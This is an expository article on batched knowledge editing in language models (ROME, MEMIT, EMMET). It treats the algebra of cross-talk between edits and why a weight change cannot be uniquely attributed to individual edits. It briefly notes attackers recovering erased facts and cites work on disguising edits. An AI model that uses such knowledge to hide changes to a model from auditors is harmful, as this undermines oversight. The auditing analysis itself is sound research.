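# Overlapping subject keys and the attribution of batched edits to language models

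## How a batch of facts is written into one weight matrix

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. It might be used to make the model name a new head of government or stop giving out a private phone number. To make an edit, one computes a change to a small part of the model's weights and adds it. Some methods write one fact at a time, while batched methods write a set of N facts with one joint change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented the best-known batched method, MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once.

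All N facts go into the same matrix, where their contributions add up entry by entry, and it is not obvious that anyone can separate them again. Attribution is the problem of assigning part of the weight change, or a changed answer, to a particular edit. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker may want to use attribution to recover information that an edit should have erased, and an auditor may want to use it to check that a published update contains only the corrections its makers claim.

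MEMIT is a locate-then-edit method. Such methods pick the layers that seem to store a fact and change their weights using a closed-form formula, so the structure of a batched edit can be derived mathematically.

### The output matrix as a memory

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state. Every layer adds two things to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token by itself. The MLP has an input matrix U and an output matrix W. With x for the normalised hidden state and σ for a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry, it computes

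k = σ(Ux), then m = Wk,

and adds m to the hidden state. The intermediate vector k is typically four times as long as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that much of the editing literature uses, x has 4,096 entries and k has 16,384. W therefore has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, about 67 million numbers.

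There are two ways to read this as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each entry of k as a separate memory cell. The entry gives how strongly the cell responds, and the matching column of W is what the cell contributes. The editing methods use an older and coarser view, the linear associative memory, which goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. In this view, the whole vector k is one key and the output Wk is the value stored under it.

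A small case shows how one matrix can hold many pairs. Take keys k₁, k₂, … of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and set

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

When the keys are perpendicular, multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁, because the products of k₁ with the other keys, such as k₂ᵀk₁, are zero. If k₁ and k₂ are not perpendicular, the result also includes some of v₂, which is called cross-talk. With more pairs than dimensions, no matrix can return every value exactly, and the natural choice is the W with the smallest total squared error.

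The evidence that facts about a subject pass through such a memory comes mainly from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, disturbed the subject's name with noise, and then restored chosen internal states to see how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of a run of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The editing methods take their key at the last token, even though an earlier token sometimes matters more. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

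It is less clear how far trained models work this way. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer can use a hand-built MLP to store facts, but on a synthetic task and with changes to the network, such as removing its residual connections. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) lists fact editing as one use of the linear picture. The uncertainty matters less for attribution, because ROME and MEMIT compute their weight change from the linear picture, and the algebra of that change holds whether or not the model stored its original facts in the same way.

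### Writing one fact

The procedure takes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In one test case from Meng and colleagues, the subject is Percy Snow, an American football player, the relation is "plays in the position of", and the object is the false "goaltender" in place of the true "linebacker". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method for editing one fact in the GPT-2 XL study, turns this triple into a weight change in three steps.

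The method first computes the subject key k. It feeds the model short random texts that end in "Percy Snow", reads the vector at the token "Snow" in the chosen layer, and averages over the texts, because the vector varies somewhat with the text before the name. The ROME paper gives the number of random prefixes as 50 in its main text and 20 in its appendix. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1. Text after the name does not affect the key, because no token in the model draws on later ones. "Percy Snow plays in the position of" and "Percy Snow was born in" therefore give the same key, which identifies the subject but contains no information about the relation.

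Next comes the target value v. With all weights frozen, the method replaces the MLP's output at "Snow" by a free vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model continues the prompt with "goaltender". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model completes "Percy Snow is a", so that the edit does not turn the man into something else altogether. The relation and the new object enter the edit only here. The difference between the target and what the layer produces already is the residual,

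r = v − Wk,

a vector of 4,096 entries in GPT-J.

The last step finds a weight change ΔW with (W + ΔW)k = v that disturbs the layer's response to other keys as little as possible. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of everything worth preserving. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, state the task as minimising ‖ΔW K₀‖² under the condition ΔW k = r. Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ. The method of Lagrange multipliers then gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ, so ΔW = ΛkᵀC⁻¹, and the condition fixes Λ. The result is the ROME formula:

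ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is an estimate, because nobody has a list of the keys a model uses for its knowledge. For ROME, Meng and colleagues computed it from 100,000 key vectors, one for each token in a sample of Wikipedia text, including tokens that were not part of any name. That sample is large enough for C to have an inverse, which requires at least as many linearly independent vectors as a key has entries.

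Every row of this ΔW is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹ and every column is a multiple of r, so the matrix has rank one. With a single edit, the whole update belongs to that edit.

### Writing a batch

MEMIT drops the demand that every new value come out exactly. It looks for the matrix that minimises one sum of squared errors over old and new pairs together:

Σ ‖(W + ΔW)kᵢ − mᵢ‖², over the preserved pairs and the N new ones.

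Put the new keys side by side as the columns of K, the target values as the columns of M, and the residuals as the columns of R = M − WK. The least-squares condition for the new matrix is

(W + ΔW)(C + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + MKᵀ,

where M₀ holds the old values. Meng and colleagues assume that training had already left W at the least-squares solution for the old pairs, so WC = M₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves ΔW(C + KKᵀ) = (M − WK)Kᵀ, and therefore

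ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

| Matrix | What it holds | Size in GPT-J for N edits |
|---|---|---|
| W and ΔW | output matrix and its change | 4,096 × 16,384 |
| K | subject keys, one per column | 16,384 × N |
| R | residuals, one per column | 4,096 × N |
| C | covariance matrix of ordinary keys | 16,384 × 16,384 |

The change has the same dimensions for ten edits as for ten thousand. Its rank equals the number of edits, N, as long as the keys and the residuals are each linearly independent, and cannot exceed 4,096.

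The scale of C matters in MEMIT, which sets C to λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, with λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. This factor determines how much weight old knowledge gets relative to new, whereas in ROME it would cancel between numerator and denominator. In the MEMIT paper's experiments, a larger λ protected unrelated facts better but made the edits less reliable, and the combined score peaked at around λ = 10,000.

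MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It optimises the target at the last of these layers, then updates them from lowest to highest. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap to the target equally among the layers not yet edited, so the update at layer 3 aims to close one sixth of the gap and the update at layer 8 aims to close all that remains. After changing one layer, it recomputes the keys and residuals for the next, so every edited layer has its own K, R, C and ΔW.

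### The overlap matrix and whitening

The formula for ΔW hides the relations among the edits inside the inverse of a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. There is an equivalent form that brings them out. Define the overlap matrix

G = KᵀC⁻¹K,

a table with N rows and N columns whose entry in row i and column j is kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ. Multiplying out shows that

KᵀC⁻¹(C + KKᵀ) = Kᵀ + GKᵀ = (I + G)Kᵀ,

with I the identity matrix. Multiply by (I + G)⁻¹ from the left and by (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ from the right, and the outcome is Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. So

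ΔW = R (I + G)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹.

Sun and colleagues derive the same expression using the Woodbury identity, a rule for inverting a matrix after a low-rank correction. The inverse of I + G always exists, even when two keys in the batch are identical, because G has no negative eigenvalues.

When a vector k reaches the edited layer, the factors of ΔW act on it from right to left. KᵀC⁻¹ compares k with each of the N subject keys and produces N numbers. (I + G)⁻¹ adjusts those numbers for the overlap among the subject keys, and R turns them into a weighted sum of residuals. If G is diagonal, the adjustment treats every edit separately, and ΔW is a sum of N independent ROME-style terms. Otherwise, every key in the batch can affect the weight on each residual.

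For a batch of one fact, MEMIT's update is ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹/(1 + g), where g = kᵀC⁻¹k. ROME's update is the same except that it divides by g instead of 1 + g. At the edited key k, MEMIT therefore adds only g/(1 + g) of the requested residual r to the matrix's output, which is 80% if g is 4 and nearly all of it if g is large.

The comparison kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ is the inner product of the two keys after each is multiplied by C^(−1/2). *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as whitening. It rescales the space so that ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. As a result, directions along which nearly all keys are large count for less in the comparison, and rare directions count for more.

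Raw similarity between keys is a poor guide to how two edits interact in MEMIT, because whitening can change it drastically. Suppose keys had only two entries and C were diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) look almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the two edits would not overlap. Whitening would also make the keys (10, 5) and (−2, 5) more similar, raising their cosine from 0.08 to 0.97.

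The entries of G are not normalised, so their size depends on the length of the whitened keys and on λ. Hu and colleagues divide kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ by kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ. This gives 1 for a key compared with itself, but it is not symmetric, because swapping the two keys changes the divisor. Whitened similarities from different papers can be compared only after checking which version each paper uses.

Two related methods share this structure. Gupta and colleagues extended ROME's exact condition to batches and called the result EMMET:

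ΔW = R G⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

EMMET needs G itself to have an inverse, which it lacks when the keys in a batch are linearly dependent. This was not a problem in EMMET's experiments, but G was often close enough to singular to make the computation unstable, so EMMET adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry. This gives it the same form as MEMIT, with a smaller constant. AlphaEdit, a later method by Fang and colleagues, replaces C⁻¹ with a matrix P that projects onto directions the preserved keys do not occupy. Sun and colleagues show that its weight change is R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP, so the relevant overlap is KᵀPK.

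### CounterFact and zsRE

Most experiments on these methods draw their edits from two collections. CounterFact, which was released with ROME, has 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects, derived from Wikidata facts. The target object in each record is false, as with Percy Snow the goaltender, so that success cannot come from what the model learned before the edit. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the true object. Snow's neighbours are other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr., and the edit should not change the model's answers about them. Some subjects have more than one record, and the MEMIT experiments removed only direct conflicts, in which two records give different objects for the same subject and relation.

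The other collection, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which phrased relations as question templates such as "What is x's job?". The edits in zsRE insert correct facts. Each record in the editing version has a statement, paraphrases and one unrelated fact drawn at random. In the ROME study, Meng and colleagues considered that random fact a weak test of damage, because an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes to facts about closely related subjects.

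On GPT-J, MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch and made the new object more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases. With 10,000 zsRE edits, the model's top answer was the requested one 96.7% of the time. Batches of this size are therefore a realistic setting for attribution, although these success rates don't measure how separable the edits are.

### What there is to attribute, and from what

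"Which edit did this?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them need not answer the others.

- Which subjects did the editor change? This asks for the names behind the columns of K. Sun and colleagues treat it as a task of its own and recover the prompts, and with them the relations, in a separate step that looks at the model's outputs. The division makes sense, given that the key contains the subject and leaves out the relation.
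- Which part of ΔW belongs to each edit? An editor who kept K and R can answer by multiplying each residual rᵢ by the i-th row of (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. These N terms add up to ΔW. But each row depends on the other keys in the batch, so the term is in general not the change that the same edit would have made alone. Someone without those records is worse off, because different choices of K and R can produce the same ΔW.
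- Which edit caused a given changed output? Suppose an edited model calls Clay Matthews Jr. a goaltender. Percy Snow's edit may be responsible, or another edit in the batch with the same new object, or several together. The effect has also passed through all the later layers, which are not linear, so a clean division of ΔW would not settle the matter by itself.

Apart from the editor's own records, the most useful evidence an investigator can have is the model's weights from before and after the edit, because subtracting one set from the other gives ΔW exactly for every edited layer. Sun and colleagues call this white-box access. They assume the investigator also knows the editing method, has C or an estimate of it, and has a list of candidate subjects that includes the edited ones.

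Someone who downloads a model may have only the edited weights, with no original to subtract from them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case for ROME, using the edited matrix to identify the relation that the edit changed. In the lowest edited layer, the edited model still produces the same keys as the original, and the same C, because the keys there depend only on weights that the edit did not change.

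A user who sees only outputs is in the weakest position. In the grey-box setting of Sun and colleagues, the investigator can compare the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before and after the edit. A user who first uses the model after the edit cannot make that comparison.

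## How one edit shows up in the response to another

Even with the editor's complete records for one layer (the keys K, the residuals R and the covariance matrix C), an investigator will usually find that the change in the layer's output at an edited subject is a mixture of several edits' residuals. The formula for ΔW gives the proportions.

### The response at the edited keys

Multiplying ΔW = R (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹ by K gives the change in output at all the edited keys at once. Since KᵀC⁻¹K is G,

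ΔW K = R H, with H = (I + G)⁻¹G.

H has N rows and N columns, and its j-th column holds the proportions for the j-th key:

ΔW kⱼ = Hⱼⱼ rⱼ + Σ Hᵢⱼ rᵢ, where the sum runs over all other edits i.

The diagonal entry Hⱼⱼ is the share of its own residual that edit j keeps. The terms in the sum are all cross-talk. If the whitened keys are perpendicular, G and H are diagonal, so there is no cross-talk.

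H also equals I − (I + G)⁻¹, so an eigenvalue g of G becomes g/(1 + g) in H, and all eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 1. Therefore, no edit keeps its whole residual, and no single other edit can have a weight above one half. H − H² also has no negative eigenvalues, so the squared weights of all the other edits at kⱼ add up to at most Hⱼⱼ(1 − Hⱼⱼ). For example, if an edit keeps 0.9 of its own residual, the square root of that sum is at most 0.3. The cross-talk can still be large, because a hundred residuals with small weights can add up to a long vector if they point in similar directions.

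H is symmetric, so r₁ appears at k₂ with the same weight as r₂ at k₁. The effects can still differ in strength, because one residual may be much longer than the other.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, use a matrix of the same form to study how edits made in English carry over to other languages. Their matrix is K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹K₂, where K₁ holds the keys of the English names and K₂ those of the translated names. It equals H when K₂ = K₁. Their interference ratio is the overall size of the off-diagonal entries (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by that of the diagonal entries. In MEMIT batches of 50 facts, the ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu.

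The ratio looks larger than the effect of any single edit because each diagonal entry in such a batch has 49 off-diagonal ones beside it. A ratio of 4 to 5 means a typical foreign weight is about 0.6 to 0.7 times the own weight. For Hindi and Urdu, a typical foreign weight is 1.1 to 2.9 times the own weight, so the response at a translated name typically contains more of each unrelated edit than of the right one. These figures don't apply to the edited keys themselves, where an edit keeps much more of its own residual. MEMIT also worked badly in this set-up. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 27% of zsRE cases and 5% of CounterFact cases, even in English.

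### Two edits with similar keys

Take two edits whose keys both have a whitened squared length kᵀC⁻¹k of 10, and let ρ be the cosine between the whitened keys. G then has 10 on the diagonal and 10ρ off it, and inverting I + G gives

own share = 1 − 11/(121 − 100ρ²)

foreign share = 10ρ/(121 − 100ρ²).

| ρ | Own share | Foreign share | Part of r₁ + r₂ delivered | Part of r₁ − r₂ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
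| 0 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.522 | 0.431 | 0.952 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 | 0 |

The last two columns come from adding and subtracting the responses at the two keys. The layer produces the part of the change that the two edits share at any ρ, but it loses the difference between them as ρ approaches 1. Overlap therefore does no harm when the two edits have the same residual. At ρ = 0.99, the layer produces 95% of each residual, compared with 91% for either edit alone. When the residuals are opposite, it produces 9% of each.

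At ρ = 0.99, the responses 0.522 r₁ + 0.431 r₂ and 0.431 r₁ + 0.522 r₂ are nearly the same vector. The change at either subject is hard to attribute to one edit because both edits contribute almost equally to it.

Moderate overlap has little effect. At ρ = 0.5 the foreign share is only 5% for g = 10, where g is the whitened squared length of each key. The fraction of the difference between the two edits that survives is g(1 − ρ)/(1 + g(1 − ρ)), which falls to one half when g(1 − ρ) = 1. This happens at ρ = 0.9 for g = 10 and at ρ = 0.99 for g = 100. At ρ = 0.99 the foreign share is 43.1% for g = 10 and 24.8% for g = 100. Because G contains C⁻¹ and C is proportional to λ, lowering λ from 15,000 to 1,500 raises g tenfold, so how easily two subjects can be separated depends on λ as well as on the subjects themselves.

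Hu and colleagues found that the normalised whitened similarity ρ between real subjects is mostly near zero but exceeds 0.95 for some pairs of different people. Two facts about the same subject have ρ = 1, and *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) addresses the resulting conflict.

### Forcing every edit to hold exactly

If G is invertible, EMMET's weight change, ΔW = R G⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, gives ΔW K = R, so each edit receives its full residual and nothing from the others. With two edits, this holds for every ρ below 1.

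In any of these formulas, each residual rᵢ has a row vector aᵢ, called its address vector, and the edit adds rᵢ multiplied by the number aᵢk to the output for an input k. For EMMET, aᵢ is the i-th row of G⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. The product a₁k must be 1 at k₁ and 0 at k₂. If the two keys are nearly identical, a₁ must be long to turn the small difference between them into a difference of 1. A long a₁ can also make a₁k large at other inputs, which changes their outputs too.

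We measure the squared length of the address vector aᵢ by aᵢCaᵢᵀ, which is proportional to the average of (aᵢk)² over ordinary text. For EMMET, this equals the i-th diagonal entry of G⁻¹, which is 1/(10(1 − ρ²)) in the example. The address vector's length therefore grows as 1/√(1 − ρ²). It is 2.3 times as long at ρ = 0.9 as without overlap, and 7.1 times as long at 0.99. Ordinary inputs pick up each residual more strongly by the same factor. Because the two address vectors point in nearly opposite directions, some of this effect cancels if r₁ and r₂ are similar, but it remains if they differ.

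MEMIT's address vectors are 1.34 times as long at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0, but only 0.88 times as long at ρ = 0.99. MEMIT allows cross-talk at the edited keys, while exact EMMET prevents it there but produces larger responses elsewhere. A changed answer about an unedited subject may therefore be what remains after two large contributions with opposite signs partly cancel.

When Gupta and colleagues ran EMMET, they added 0.1 to the diagonal of G. This makes the method equivalent to MEMIT with a C one tenth as large, so it is no longer exact. In the two-edit example, g = 10 then behaves like g = 100, and the foreign share at ρ = 0.99 is 0.248, not zero.

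In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the two methods performed almost identically on batches of up to 10,000 facts, although EMMET needed a larger weight on preservation to reach the same peak performance. They suspect that exactness helps little because the averaged key is an approximation. That seems plausible, and it also limits how much exactness can help with attribution, because the key the model computes from an actual prompt differs slightly from the average and a long address vector magnifies the difference.

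### Two definitions of an edit's part

With the editor's records, ΔW splits into one term per edit. Write A for C + KKᵀ. The term for edit i, its component, is then rᵢkᵢᵀA⁻¹. Another natural definition of the part due to edit i is counterfactual. Take edit i out of the batch, compute the weight change ΔW₋ᵢ for the remaining edits, and see what has changed. For the full batch, ΔW A = RKᵀ. For the smaller batch,

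ΔW₋ᵢ(A − kᵢkᵢᵀ) = RKᵀ − rᵢkᵢᵀ.

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

ΔW − ΔW₋ᵢ = (rᵢ − ΔW₋ᵢkᵢ) kᵢᵀA⁻¹.

The component and this leave-one-out difference share the address vector kᵢᵀA⁻¹, but the component multiplies it by rᵢ and the difference multiplies it by rᵢ − ΔW₋ᵢkᵢ. The subtracted vector is the change the other edits would produce at kᵢ if edit i were absent. With edit i in the batch, the cross-talk at kᵢ is this vector multiplied by 1 − Hᵢᵢ. The two definitions therefore agree only if edit i receives no cross-talk.

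When the keys overlap heavily, an edit's component and its leave-one-out difference disagree by a large amount. In the two-edit case at ρ = 0.99, edit 2 on its own would write 0.9 r₂ at k₁. The component of edit 1 contains r₁, while its leave-one-out difference contains r₁ − 0.9 r₂. If the two requested changes are the same, the leave-one-out difference is a tenth of the component, because edit 2 would still make most of the change without edit 1. If the requested changes are opposite, the leave-one-out difference is 1.9 times the component.

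The right definition depends on the purpose. Only the components add up to ΔW, so they suit someone who wants to divide an existing matrix among the edits. Leave-one-out shows what would happen if the editor withdrew a fact and reran the batch.

Subtracting one edit's component from a batched update does not give the matrix that MEMIT would have computed without that edit. After the component of edit 1 is subtracted from the two-edit matrix at ρ = 0.99, edit 2 still has only 0.522 of its residual at its own key, because its address vector is the one MEMIT computed for a batch containing k₁. A fresh run with edit 2 alone would give it 0.909. To get the fresh-run result, an auditor has to subtract the leave-one-out difference instead.

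Work on long streams of edits uses the same formula to add an edit instead of removing one. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights by multiplying the current model's error on the new fact, v − Wk, by a gain that depends on all the keys so far. Because W includes the earlier edits, the error already accounts for their effect at the new key.

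### Edits made one after another

Corrections often arrive over time, and the editor applies each one to a model that already contains the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues analyze this case for ROME. The i-th edit applies the ROME formula to Wᵢ₋₁, the weights after the earlier edits, so its residual is vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ.

Immediately after edit j, the output at kⱼ is exactly the target vⱼ. Each later edit then adds its own change, which also acts on kⱼ. After n edits the output has moved away from its target by

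Wₙkⱼ − vⱼ = Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), summed over the later edits i > j,

with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ/(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

Later edits can weaken earlier ones, so the last of n edits holds exactly, while the first is subject to interference from the n − 1 edits after it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting loss retroactive edit forgetting.

Earlier edits also affect later ones, because the weight change for edit i contains the error vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ, which depends on all the edits before it. If edit 1 has already moved the output at k₂, part of edit 2's weight change reverses that movement. The table shows the outcome in the two-edit example at ρ = 0.99. Every row uses the same targets, and both residuals are measured on the original weights.

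| Procedure | Response at k₁ | Response at k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.522 r₁ + 0.431 r₂ | 0.431 r₁ + 0.522 r₂ |
| EMMET, one batch, exact | r₁ | r₂ |
| ROME, edit 1 then edit 2 | 0.020 r₁ + 0.990 r₂ | r₂ |
| MEMIT, edit 1 then edit 2 | 0.099 r₁ + 0.900 r₂ | 0.082 r₁ + 0.909 r₂ |

When edit 2 is applied after edit 1, it almost entirely replaces edit 1, even at edit 1's own key. If the order is reversed, edit 1 replaces edit 2 in the same way. The same two requests therefore produce different matrices, and an investigator who knows both requests but not their order cannot tell which one accounts for the change at either subject.

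This order dependence can be avoided if the keys and targets are fixed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an editor who keeps the matrix A and adds kkᵀ to it for each new key can reproduce MEMIT's batch solution after each edit. The final weights then do not depend on the order of the edits, apart from rounding errors that can build up over many steps. However, editors usually optimise each new target on the already edited model, which brings back some order dependence.

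Even when edits applied in different orders produce the same final matrix, the change each one contributes depends on the order. The first edit contributes the change it would have made alone, and the last contributes its leave-one-out difference. Comparing saved copies of the weights after each update therefore attributes the overlap to whichever edit came first. Averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory, would remove this dependence, but N edits have N! orders.

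Experiments show that sequential edits interfere with each other, but they don't separate cross-talk from general damage to the model. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 sequential ROME edits to GPT-J, using true facts from zsRE, the edited model gave the requested answer in 21.0% of cases, compared with 26.4% for the unedited model. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, so most of the failure probably didn't come from particular edits overwriting one another. Liu and colleagues report that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, applied sequentially to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both break down after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, while batch editing still works at 10,000.

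Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, come closer to measuring the interference itself. At each edit's key, they take the squared length of the response to all the edits together and subtract the squared length of the response to that edit alone. They call the difference superimposed noise. As the average noise rose, editing success fell slowly at first, then sharply beyond some threshold.

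Their expansion of this quantity contains factors for how strongly kₑ activates the address vectors of other edits and for how much the residuals of different edits overlap. These activations were much smaller with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. After 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL, the requested answer ranked first in 85.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 25.7% with MEMIT.

Superimposed noise differs from cross-talk in the sense of H because it compares only lengths. Cross-talk that turns the response in another direction without changing its length counts as zero, and cross-talk that shortens the response counts as negative. The measure can show that many edits are disturbing each other, but not which edit changed a given output.

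### Several layers

H describes one layer, whereas MEMIT usually edits several. The single-layer case is still realistic, because Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer and could write batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond these sizes, spreading the edits over several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B.

Cross-talk in one layer affects the next through the residuals. Let the columns of D be the gaps between the current hidden states and their targets at the last edited layer. In GPT-J the lowest edited layer aims to close one sixth of each gap, and if later layers pass its additions on unchanged, the remaining gaps are

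D − DH/6 = D(I − H/6).

Column j of this matrix contains parts of the other edits' gaps, with negative weights where H has positive ones. The next layer therefore receives a residual for edit j that includes a correction for cross-talk from the layer below, so its component for edit j also depends on the other edits.

The correction is weak when keys are very similar. If all six layers had the same H, the two-edit case at ρ = 0.99 would end with an own share of 0.60 and a foreign share of 0.39, compared with 0.52 and 0.43 for a single layer.

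Real layers change the additions they pass on. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that one pass of MEMIT often leaves the last edited layer short of its target, because the attention and MLP blocks in between react to the altered hidden state. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) compares the weight change that MEMIT makes in a layer with the change that a residual computed directly for that layer would produce. The error grows with the distance from the target layer and with the size of the batch. In a large batch, the components in the lowest edited layers are therefore the least accurate record of what each edit was meant to do.

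Edits to layer 3 also change the keys in layer 4. A key in layer 4 is computed from the hidden state that reaches that layer, and in an edited GPT-J that state includes layer 3's response to the subject, which contains cross-talk from other edits. The key of one edit in layer 4 therefore depends on the residuals of every edit that overlaps with it in layer 3.

The components still add up to ΔW in each layer if they are computed from that layer's own K and R. The leave-one-out formula is exact only in the lowest edited layer. Removing an edit there changes the keys and residuals of the other edits in all the layers above, so the exact answer requires rerunning the whole procedure.

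An investigator who knows the subject can compute the keys the editor used without the editor's records. A key depends only on the layers below it, and MEMIT finishes editing layers 3 and 4 before it edits layer 5. The finished model therefore produces the same keys in layer 5 that the editor used, apart from the effect of the random texts placed before the name. The original model gives the right keys only in layer 3. C should still come from the original model, because the editor estimates it there.

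The change at an edited layer also only weakly predicts the model's final answer. In cross-lingual experiments, Verma and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22, reliably above zero, between the mismatch at the edited layer and the resulting loss in editing success. A large change in a hidden state has little effect on the answer if it points in a direction that barely alters the scores of the competing words.

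## Why the weight change alone does not determine the edits

An investigator who lacks the editor's records has only ΔW and the covariance matrix C. Factoring ΔW into keys and residuals does not give a unique answer, because many different batches produce exactly the same ΔW. This is true even when all the keys are perpendicular, so overlap between keys is not the cause.

### Different batches with the same weight change

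Multiplying MEMIT's formula by C from the right removes C⁻¹:

ΔW C = B Kᵀ, with B = R (I + G)⁻¹.

The columns b₁, …, b_N of B are the residuals after MEMIT's adjustment for overlap, and the product is the sum b₁k₁ᵀ + … + b_N k_Nᵀ. Take any N by N matrix T that has an inverse, and replace K by KTᵀ and B by BT⁻¹. Then

(BT⁻¹)(KTᵀ)ᵀ = BT⁻¹TKᵀ = BKᵀ,

so ΔW stays the same, although each new key is now a weighted sum of the old ones.

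This would matter less if MEMIT could never have produced the new pair, but it could. The new keys have the overlap matrix TGTᵀ. If an editor gives MEMIT these keys together with the residuals

R′ = BT⁻¹(I + TGTᵀ),

the formula returns the original ΔW. Sun and colleagues derive a more general expression for R′ in a proof about disguising edits, and it reduces to this one when the new keys are mixtures of the old. For EMMET the residuals are simply RTᵀ, which mixes them in the same proportions as the keys.

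The smallest example needs two edits. Let C be the identity matrix, and let the keys be e₁ and e₂, two perpendicular vectors of length one. G is then the identity as well, MEMIT delivers half of each residual, and

ΔW = ½ (r₁e₁ᵀ + r₂e₂ᵀ).

Now take the keys (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, with the residuals (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and (r₁ − r₂)/√2. These keys are also perpendicular and of length one, so MEMIT again delivers half of each residual:

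ΔW = ¼ [(r₁ + r₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ + (r₁ − r₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ].

The mixed terms r₁e₂ᵀ and r₂e₁ᵀ cancel, which leaves the same matrix as before. The two batches contain different requests about different subjects, but the edited model responds identically to every prompt, so experiments on the model cannot distinguish the batches either.

In GPT-J, K and R together contain 20,480N numbers for N edits, but a rank-N matrix with the dimensions of ΔW has only 20,480N − N² degrees of freedom. ΔW therefore leaves N² numbers undetermined, which are the entries of T. For a single edit, T is one number that sets the scale, so the editor could have used a key twice as long with a suitably rescaled residual. The directions of the key and the residual are still fixed up to sign. For 100 edits, 10,000 numbers are free.

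The sequential rule of Liu and colleagues, which they also derived for AlphaEdit, ends at the same solution as a batch edit. If an editor uses this rule, it is also impossible to tell from ΔW whether the facts were written together or one after another.

The same ambiguity arises in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that stores its weight change as a product of two thin matrices. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) treats all pairs of factors related by an invertible matrix as one update because they make the model behave identically.

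MEMIT edits several layers, but their combined weight changes still do not determine the edits. Cohen and Gillis (2017), in *Dictionary-based Tensor Canonical Polyadic Decomposition*, point out that a matrix of rank above one never has a unique factorisation without extra constraints, whereas an array with three indices usually does. The weight changes of several layers do not form such an array, because the keys differ from layer to layer. The residuals are related across layers, but if T is a rotation, the same T can mix the keys and residuals of every layer without changing that relation.

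### Why singular vectors are not edits

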